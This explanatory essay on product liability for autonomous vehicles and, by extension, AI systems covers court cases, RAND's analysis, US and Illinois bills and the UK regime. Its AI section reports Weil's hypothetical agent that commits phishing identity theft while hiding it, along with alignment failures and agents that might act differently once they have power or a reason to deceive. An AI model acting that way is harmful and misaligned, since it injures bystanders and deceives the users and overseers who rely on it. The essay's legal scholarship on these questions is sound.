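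A federal standard can bar a lawsuit that conflicts with it, even without an express instruction from Congress. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the plaintiffs argued that Honda should have put an air bag in a 1987 car. The federal standard had required automatic protection in only some cars of that year, because the regulator wanted to introduce it gradually and with a mix of devices. The Supreme Court barred the claim by five votes to four, because a verdict that every car needed an air bag would have undermined that plan.

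In a similar case, *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), the Court reached the opposite result. The standard let manufacturers choose between a lap belt and a lap-and-shoulder belt for certain inner seats, and Mazda had fitted a lap belt. The Court held, eight to nothing, that the family of a woman who died wearing one could sue, because no important purpose of the regulator depended on preserving that choice. Together, the cases mean that to have a claim preempted, a manufacturer must show that the claim would obstruct something the regulator was trying to achieve, not merely that its design was legal.

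### Keeping the driver responsible

No-fault insurance pays crash victims from their own policies, whoever caused the crash. Twelve states used it for ordinary cars when RAND wrote, and it had cost more than its supporters hoped. It would spare victims having to prove what went wrong inside a computer. However, no-fault laws generally restrict suits between motorists but not claims against manufacturers, so a legislature that wanted to protect manufacturers would have to bar those claims as well.

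RAND also described an "irrebuttable presumption" of driver control, a rule that treats someone as the driver whatever the evidence shows. One person would be responsible for each vehicle, even while it was driving itself. An owner would pay for a software error they could neither see nor correct, and a victim could often claim against only a $25,000 insurance policy. The rule makes even less sense for driverless taxis. It is implausible to treat the passenger as the driver, and if the law names the operating company instead, responsibility returns to the manufacturer.

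### The 70 percent and 90 percent systems

RAND preferred to leave the matter to courts, which already use cost-benefit tests, and recommended that they compare the expected costs of an autonomous vehicle with those of a conventional car. RAND itself raised the main objection, which is about how much credit a manufacturer should get when it could have built a safer system. If a crash-prevention system works 70 percent of the time, but more work would have raised that to 90 percent, someone may be hurt in a crash that only the better system would have prevented. The court would then have to decide whether to credit the manufacturer for all the crashes its system did prevent.

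A hypothetical example shows why either answer can go wrong. Without a crash-prevention system there are 100 crashes a year, costing $50,000 each. The manufacturer earns $300,000 a year selling a version that prevents 70 percent of them. Preventing 90 percent would cost it another $400,000 a year, and buyers will not pay extra for that. The improvement is still worth making, because preventing 20 more crashes a year would save $1 million.

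The 70 percent system passes easily if courts count every prevented crash, since it prevents $3.5 million of harm. But if they consider only the improvement it lacks, the system is defective and the manufacturer owes $1 million to the victims of the 20 crashes.

| Manufacturer's choice | Crashes left | Profit if courts count every prevented crash | Profit if courts look only at the missing improvement |
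|---|---|---|---|
| No system | 100 | $0 | $0 |
| 70 percent system | 30 | $300,000 | −$700,000 |
| 90 percent system | 10 | −$100,000 | −$100,000 |

Neither test leads the manufacturer to produce the best system. Under the generous test, it sells the 70 percent system and has no reason to improve it. Under the strict test, it sells nothing, and all 100 crashes happen.

The result depends on how much buyers will pay. If they would pay $150,000 more for the 90 percent system, it would be the most profitable choice under the strict test, but the 70 percent system would still be the most profitable under the generous test. The strict test is therefore most likely to deter companies from offering an optional feature with a thin profit margin, such as early automatic braking. A company whose whole business is driverless taxis cannot leave out the driving system.

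The strict test also fails here because a manufacturer that doesn't sell the system pays nothing. If victims could sue over the missing system, withholding it would be expensive too, and selling the 90 percent system would be the cheapest option. RAND reported that such suits had mixed success. One of them, *Geier*, was held to be preempted, so preemption can remove a pressure to improve safety as well as a deterrent to it.

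If improving the system from 70 to 90 percent kept it off the market for a year, 70 avoidable crashes would happen during the wait. The better system would prevent 20 more crashes each year, so it would need three and a half years to make up for them. RAND asked whether a court should count those losses but did not settle the question. Software updates make the choice less stark, because a manufacturer can release the 70 percent system and improve it later. A court could then ask whether the company fixed a known weakness quickly enough.

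### Leave the law alone, or replace it?

John Villasenor responded directly to RAND in *Products Liability and Driverless Cars*, a 2014 paper for Brookings, a Washington think tank. He argued that courts had adapted product liability to new technologies for half a century and could do so again. He thought Congress should not displace state lawsuits, because it would have to guess the right liability rules and impose any mistakes on every state. He accepted a few narrow statutes, such as one protecting a carmaker whose car another company has converted to drive itself. He also thought state courts would probably draw on federal safety standards once those standards existed.

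As evidence, Villasenor cited electronic stability control, which helps drivers keep control on slippery roads and saved more than 2,200 lives from 2008 to 2010 without overwhelming the courts. It is weaker evidence about driverless cars, because a human still drives a car with stability control and usually takes the blame for a crash. His optimism about driverless cars was largely a prediction, though the industry's expansion under existing law has so far supported it. He conceded that the law was less settled on what a manufacturer must do for its customers when it discovers a new risk after the sale.

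Johnson (2021), in *Overhyping Mass Torts for Autonomous Vehicles*, criticized proposals to combine preemption with a vaccine-style fund. One advocate, Tracy Hresko Pearl, had estimated that a tax of less than $1,000 on each vehicle sold would finance such a fund. Johnson argued that a wave of lawsuits large enough to destroy the industry was unlikely, and that a fund might weaken the incentive for safety. Some victims also want to hold the company accountable, and a payment from a fund does not do that. The incentive argument is strongest against a flat tax, which charges careful and careless manufacturers the same amount per vehicle. A fund could instead charge more to companies whose cars crash more often.

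Richard Epstein, a law professor known for defending strict liability, wanted liability rules to stay the same even as traffic rules changed with technology. *Liability Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (Epstein, 2020) proposes that every autonomous vehicle carry an identifier naming one solvent party liable for the harm the vehicle causes. That party could then recover from suppliers or others who were at fault. In collisions between strangers, a court would assign liability to whoever broke the rules of the road, regardless of how much care anyone took. The manufacturer would therefore win Smith's stop-sign case, because the other driver broke the rule. A weakness of this approach is that the manufacturer would win even if its car could easily have avoided the crash.

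*Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin, 2019) proposes replacing tort law with a fund financed by the manufacturers of highly automated vehicles. Once these vehicles made up about a quarter of registered vehicles, the fund would pay for every bodily injury arising from their operation. Victims would not have to prove a defect, but they would give up the right to sue.

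In terms of the rule m(1−r) > s, the plan would make manufacturers pay for more of the remaining crashes but could lower the cost of each one, since nobody would have to litigate the software. Manufacturers would save money on every injury they prevented, so their incentive for safety could be stronger than under a test of reasonable design. But the plan shifts responsibility to manufacturers, which RAND thought might cause delay, and relies on pass-through to make the cost bearable. It was also proposed for a time when these vehicles are common, so it offers little help to a company deciding whether to sell the first ones.

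### What legislatures have done

Congress has not capped liability for autonomous vehicles. The main federal proposal is the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026. Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes it as the third version, after failed bills in 2017 and 2021. Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reports that it would preempt state autonomous vehicle laws. This preemption would not shield manufacturers from lawsuits.

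The *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* would stop states from prohibiting the manufacture or sale of an automated driving system if its manufacturer has prepared a safety case, which is a documented argument, with evidence, that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk. States also could not demand their own crash reports, but they would keep control of traffic laws, registration, insurance and several other subjects. The list of activities a state may not prohibit covers making, selling and importing vehicles but not operating them, so it is unclear how far the bill would override state permits for driverless taxis.

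Under a separate savings clause for lawsuits, compliance with the safety-case and crash-reporting requirements "does not exempt a person from liability at common law". A manufacturer could therefore prepare a flawless safety case and still lose a suit over a defective design. The clause matters because the bill bars any conflicting state "requirement", a word the Supreme Court has read in other statutes to include duties under tort law.

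Some claims could still be preempted despite the clause. The statute in *Geier* had a very similar one, and the Court held that it did not protect claims that conflicted with a federal objective. Manufacturers who only have to write a safety case remain free to choose their designs, so most claims would probably survive, as in *Williamson*. But the bill also forbids federal standards from requiring manual controls in fully driverless vehicles. If someone sued because a car had no brake pedal, the manufacturer could argue that Congress had deliberately allowed that design.

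Safety advocate Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety complained at a hearing that manufacturers would not have to submit their safety cases routinely, Smart Cities Dive reports. The bill as introduced requires them to provide one when the regulator asks. With so little advance review, lawsuits would remain an important check on the quality of those safety cases.

According to FastDemocracy's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), the bill's last action was a 12–11 subcommittee vote on 10 February that sent it to the full House Energy and Commerce Committee. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) reported in June that the committee had not reached a bipartisan consensus, though its leaders hoped to attach the bill to a larger highway bill. Despite the article's title, the full House had not passed that highway bill; a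 committee had approved it by 62 votes to 2. The highway bill contains rules for driverless trucks, including a requirement for a safety case showing that they drive at least as safely as humans.

The highway bill was still not law in mid-November. Wilson (2026), in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*, reports that Rick Larsen, the Democrat likely to lead the House transportation committee, did not intend to start from scratch. Obando (2026), in *Infrastructure contractors dodged a funding cliff, but another looms on Dec. 11*, gives 11 December as the deadline for extending the existing programmes. The SELF DRIVE Act thus appears to have still been in committee at the start of December 2026, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in early January unless both houses pass it.

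Trial lawyers and technology companies have also been fighting in the states. Uber backed a proposed California ballot measure for 2026 that would guarantee crash victims at least 75 percent of what they recover, which in effect limits lawyers' fees. Trial lawyers responded with proposals to make ride-hailing companies more accountable. A fee limit would leave damages unchanged, but fewer lawyers might take difficult cases against autonomous vehicle manufacturers because product cases need costly experts.

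A 2018 British law, which the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 carries forward, requires the insurer to pay first when an insured vehicle injures someone in a crash it causes while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The 2024 Act requires authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, which is a higher bar than RAND's average driver. It also makes a company answerable to the regulator for how each vehicle drives. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

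The British approach pays victims quickly and leaves the insurer and the manufacturer, which can both afford a legal dispute, to argue over the software. The manufacturer can still end up paying, so it has a reason to improve the car, though an insurer may not pursue small claims. American states could not simply copy the rule, because it relies on the unlimited cover that British drivers must carry for injuries to other people. An American insurer that paid first under a $25,000 policy would leave a badly injured victim to sue the manufacturer for the rest.

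## The same argument applied to AI in general

The argument about delay also applies to technologies other than cars. Suppose a developer must pay for the harm its technology causes, but much of the benefit goes to people who never pay the developer. The developer then weighs all of the harm against only part of the benefit, and may hold back a technology that would have done more good than harm.

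Let B be the total benefit, H the harm, K the cost of developing the technology and c the share of the benefit that the developer can charge for. Society gains from a release if B − H > K. A developer that pays for all the harm gains only if cB − H > K. In an invented example comparing two products, c is 40 percent and amounts are in millions of dollars.

| | Safer product | More dangerous product |
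|---|---|---|
| Total benefit | 100 | 100 |
| Harm | 30 | 90 |
| Development cost | 20 | 20 |
| Net gain to society | 50 | −10 |
| Developer's profit with full liability | −10 | −70 |
| Developer's profit with immunity | 20 | 20 |
| Developer's profit with full liability and a subsidy of 60 | 50 | −10 |

Full liability keeps the safer product off the market, which costs society $50 million. Immunity brings it to market, but also the dangerous product, because the developer's profit is then the same for both. A subsidy equal to the benefit that outsiders receive for free would bring only the safer product to market, if a government could estimate that benefit. In practice, developers don't pay for all the harm either, since some victims cannot prove what hurt them or cannot afford to sue. If enough victims go uncompensated, too many dangerous products reach the market.

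So a case for immunity needs evidence that the product does more good than harm. RAND met this requirement by limiting its argument to vehicles that save lives on balance.

### The case for limits

Dean Ball, a policy writer who later advised the White House on AI, reached a similar position from the history of American tort law, without mentioning RAND or autonomous vehicles. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* (Hyperdimensional, 2025), he calls the twentieth-century expansion of product liability a failure. He says it drove vaccine makers out of the market, raised malpractice premiums by 30 percent a year around 1980, and led towns to remove the diving boards from their swimming pools. His second Hyperdimensional essay adds that innovative technologies such as Covid vaccines, rocket launches, cell phone towers and social media have often had some protection from lawsuits.

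This list is suggestive, but it includes only successes that had protection and leaves out those that had none, such as driver assistance. Ball concedes that the evidence on how many lives strict liability saved is mixed. He also corrected his first essay, which had said that strict liability covers design defects. An influential 1998 guide for judges had moved those claims to a cost-benefit test, which is closer to negligence. The correction matters because most claims against AI developers would probably be about design. Galasso and Luo's study of medical implants is better evidence for his case than this list.

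Ball wants to change the law. Software companies have mostly escaped tort claims, but no general statute protects them, and he expects courts to start holding AI developers liable whatever legislatures do. He therefore suggests two compromises. Developers could accept a regulator like the Food and Drug Administration in return for a safe harbor, meaning protection from lawsuits for companies that comply. Or an industry body could set best practices, and companies that followed them would be protected from lawsuits. A company that thought it had a better method could ignore the practices and rely on its insurance.

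Ball's more original idea is a return to contracts. AI systems acting for the developer and the customer would negotiate who pays for what, so a florist might get more generous terms than a hospital. Developers who took part would receive a shield against tort claims. The difficulty is that bystanders would not be party to these contracts. Ball says the contracts could provide for compensating third parties, but bystanders would have no say in the amount. A reader who commented on the Hyperdimensional essay objected on economic grounds that developers can spend more on safety and bystanders can't, so leaving the loss with bystanders results in developers taking too little care.

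Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, defended a different limit, a federal moratorium on state AI laws. Weil's *The Case for AI Liability* (2025) summarizes and disputes his reasons. Frazier thinks that inconsistent state liability rules would stifle innovation and hurt small developers most, that norms for AI are too unsettled for tort law to rely on, and that judges and state governments lack the expertise to apply liability consistently. At the time, the House's 2025 budget bill included a ten-year moratorium. The Senate removed it that July by 99 votes to 1, but Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* (2026) describes continued attempts at sweeping preemption.

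### The case for liability

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, draws the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. A regulator has to decide in advance how dangerous AI is, and experts disagree widely about that. A liability rule can work without their agreement because developers pay according to the harm that actually occurs. Weil also thinks strict liability would reduce the patchwork that worries Frazier, because developers would have to pay for any harm, and the rule would not include a list of precautions that could differ from state to state. States could still differ on which harms count and how much victims recover.

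Weil's main worry about negligence is that courts apply it narrowly. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have been enough. Weil expects courts to ask AI developers whether they followed established safety practices, but not whether they should have built the system at all.

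Weil gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides that the easiest way is to steal identities through phishing emails, and it hides what it is doing. The user was not careless, and the victims may be unable to name a precaution that the developer should have taken, in which case nobody pays. A Rhode Island bill that Weil helped to draft would make the developer liable if the agent's conduct would be a tort had a human done it, and neither the user nor any company that modified the system intended or could have foreseen it.

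Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, defends negligence as a liability rule for foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which other companies build products. Negligence partly answers the delay argument, because a developer that takes reasonable care does not pay for the accidents that still happen. But the phishing victims would then recover nothing from a developer that had taken reasonable care. Negligence also gives developers less certainty than it seems to, because the field changes so quickly that the standard of reasonable care does not stay settled for long.

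On innovation, Weil replies that if AI is as valuable as Frazier believes, developers will have ample reason to build it even after paying for the harm it causes. This is true only if developers capture enough of that value, and the delay argument is that they may not. Investors seem to think that the leading companies will. Transformer reports that Anthropic, one of the largest AI developers, raised $65 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of $900 billion. But investors may be assuming that courts will remain lenient toward software. A small company, or one that gives its models away, captures much less of the value, so liability is more likely to deter it.

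### Easier rules for cars, stricter rules for agents

In *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (2024), Weil, Pistillo and colleagues apply the delay argument to autonomous vehicles but reject it for AI agents, which plan and act for a user with little supervision. Unlike Ball, they draw directly on the literature about cars, including the 2009 report by Kalra, Anderson and Wachs that preceded RAND's guide. A Japanese insurer's research company funded the work and supplied two of the seven authors, and a third works for the insurer itself. The insurer could benefit from one of the paper's recommendations, compulsory insurance.

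Their reasoning depends on why a system causes harm. In a capability failure, the system isn't good enough for its task, as when a car fails to recognise a pedestrian. In an alignment failure, the system can do the task but pursues goals that conflict with the user's. In misuse, a person directs the system to do harm. Weil and colleagues expect capability failures to become rarer as AI improves, but alignment failures to become more dangerous, because a more capable system can do more damage when its goals are wrong, and capabilities have advanced faster than alignment.

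This is a forecast, and they offer no data on harm rates to support it. They also note that capability failures could increase if people give AI harder tasks faster than it improves, and that businesses will probably supervise agents less as ordinary mistakes become rarer, which leaves more room for the rare failure that matters. Still, the distinction explains why a good safety record means more for a car, since millions of uneventful miles are direct evidence about the failures that cars mostly have. An agent might behave differently once it has more power or a reason to deceive, so a million uneventful tasks reveal less about it.

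Weil and colleagues worry that existing product liability may be too strict for autonomous cars. They would have courts ask whether a reasonable human driver would have avoided the crash, rather than whether a better design was possible. They also describe law professor Mark Geistfeld's proposal to protect a manufacturer from design-defect claims if testing before sale showed its vehicle to be at least twice as safe as conventional ones and it warned buyers of the remaining risks. Either rule would weaken the incentive to improve a car that had already passed the test. Manufacturers also seem to need relief from liability less than they did in 2024, since Waymo has expanded to 14 cities without it.

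They think negligence and product liability both leave gaps for AI agents. If nobody knows how to align an agent reliably, a plaintiff can't point to a better design. Product liability may not apply if a court treats the agent as a service. They therefore favour strict liability, which courts could adopt in two ways, though neither would be easy.

Under the doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities, a company that blasts with dynamite pays for the damage however careful it was. Courts have never applied this doctrine to software development, and one common version of the test weighs an activity's value to the community, which developers would stress. Another approach is to treat the developer or user like an employer, who pays for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. But an employer does not pay when an employee is acting purely for their own purposes. An AI agent that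 pursues its own goals is arguably doing the same, so the doctrine could fail in the cases that most worry Weil and colleagues.

They would also let courts award punitive damages for near misses. Suppose an agent causes $50,000 of damage and creates a 0.001 percent chance of a disaster costing $5 trillion. The expected cost of that disaster is $50 million, which the developer would pay on top of the $50,000. The logic is right, because the developer pays for the risk before a disaster makes payment impossible. But if the true chance were 0.0001 percent, the correct figure would be $5 million, and no court has the data to determine which chance is right. Such unpredictable awards would create the same uncertainty that Smith warned about for cars.

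### How far the comparison with cars holds

Human drivers and autonomous vehicles travel the same streets, so anyone can compare their crashes per million miles. Some uses of AI allow a similar comparison. For example, a hospital could count the tumours its doctors miss with and without an AI tool. But a general-purpose model has no single human counterpart, and for the worst risks there is hardly any record to compare it with. To know whether a model has made a biological attack more likely, one would need to know how likely the attack was without it.

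A car crash seldom kills more than a few people, so a manufacturer and its insurer can learn from many small accidents. Risk from AI is more concentrated than risk from cars, because many businesses run their agents on models from a handful of developers. Weil and colleagues compare this with the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024, which disabled computers around the world at once.

The comparison between autonomous vehicles and AI in general holds best for strangers who have no contract with the developer, because both technologies injure them. But pedestrians as a group gain from safer cars, whereas people whose identities an AI agent steals while building a business may get nothing from that business. Adding up benefits and harms across society would hide this difference.

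Finally, an AI disaster could cost more than any developer owns. A company with $10 billion in assets loses the same $10 billion whether it causes $10 billion of harm or $1 trillion, so bankruptcy already caps its liability. Ball and Weil largely agree on this point. In Hyperdimensional, Ball concedes that liability gives companies only a weak reason to guard against catastrophes, and suggests collective insurance like the nuclear industry's. Weil and colleagues want compulsory insurance and near-miss damages. Both positions imply that lawsuits need a supplement for the largest harms, which is a poor reason to remove them without a replacement.

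### The bills

A 2026 Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), came close to doing that. Under the bill, a developer would not be liable for a "critical harm" unless it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A critical harm means at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage. It must also involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or conduct by the model without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime if a human did it. The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations or at a computing cost above $100 million.

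A developer would earn the shield by publishing a safety protocol, following it before releasing the model, and publishing a report on its risk assessments. The protocol must describe the developer's tests and safeguards, but the bill sets no level of safety they must achieve. A developer could skip both documents if it reasonably foresaw no material difference between the new model and one it had already evaluated. It could also qualify through an agreement to follow the European Union's safety requirements or to let a federal agency evaluate its models.

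Under SB 3444's threshold, a developer whose carelessness led to 99 serious injuries could face ordinary lawsuits, but it might owe nothing if there were one more victim. The bill's $1 billion threshold is less than a sixtieth of what Anthropic raised in May, so the bill would remove liability for many harms that a large developer could pay for. The nuclear and vaccine laws at least left victims with a fund or an insurance pool to claim from, but SB 3444 creates neither.

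OpenAI supported the bill. According to Quartz (2026), its spokesperson said that such approaches reduce the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses, and a colleague testified against a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements". The second aim resembles RAND's concern about delay, but OpenAI's statement does not mention any product that liability was holding back. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that it would be very hard to prove a developer had acted intentionally.

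Anthropic backed a rival bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261* (2026), which would require developers of frontier models and providers of large chatbots to publish and follow a plan for public safety and child protection. It would also set up a system for reporting safety incidents. Munis adds that developers would be liable if their models caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Anthropic said it wanted to combine transparency with accountability.

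Two federal bills from 2025 show the same split. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the RISE Act to protect developers when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer uses their AI to serve a client. The developer would have to publish technical documentation, including the system's known limits, and would lose protection for recklessness or fraud. Lummis presented this as trading transparency for legal certainty. The bill fits capability failures best. It resembles proposals to keep the driver responsible, but it is more reasonable here because a doctor can check an AI's advice and usually carries malpractice insurance.

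The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers under federal law. The senators wanted to give companies a financial reason to design safer systems. They introduced the bill shortly after parents told a Senate hearing about chatbots' role in their children's suicides. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026) takes a similar approach.

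| Bill | Effect on lawsuits | What the developer must provide | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 3444 | Bars most claims over critical harms | Safety protocol and transparency report | Back in the Senate's Assignments Committee since 22 May 2026 |
| SB 3261 | Adds liability for harm to children | Safety and child protection plan | Sent to a Senate panel on AI in February 2026 |
| RISE Act | Bars many claims when a professional uses the AI | Technical documentation | Introduced in the Senate in June 2025 |
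| AI LEAD Act | Creates a federal product liability claim | No advance showing of safety | Introduced in the Senate in September 2025 |

The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) records that the bill returned to the Assignments Committee after missing a series of deadlines. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* had already cited events in Illinois as a sign that OpenAI was adjusting to a change in political mood. Any of these four bills not passed by the end of its legislature's term in January 2027 will lapse.

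Illinois lawmakers passed another bill, SB 315, almost unanimously in May. It requires the largest developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and to pay for yearly outside audits starting in 2028. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July and that the auditors will check whether companies comply with their own standards. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* points out that injured people cannot sue under the new law. This differs from immunity, because it does not by itself stop them from suing for negligence. A plaintiff might use a company's published plan as evidence of what reasonable care required.

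None of these measures requires a developer to show that its system is safer than whatever it replaces. SB 3444 and the RISE Act would grant protection in return for documents, but a developer could publish accurate documents about a dangerous model. The AI LEAD Act's test for design defects compares a system with a reasonable alternative design, not with a human. The pending highway bill would require a safety case for driverless trucks, which comes closer to RAND's condition, but that rule would not apply to AI models.
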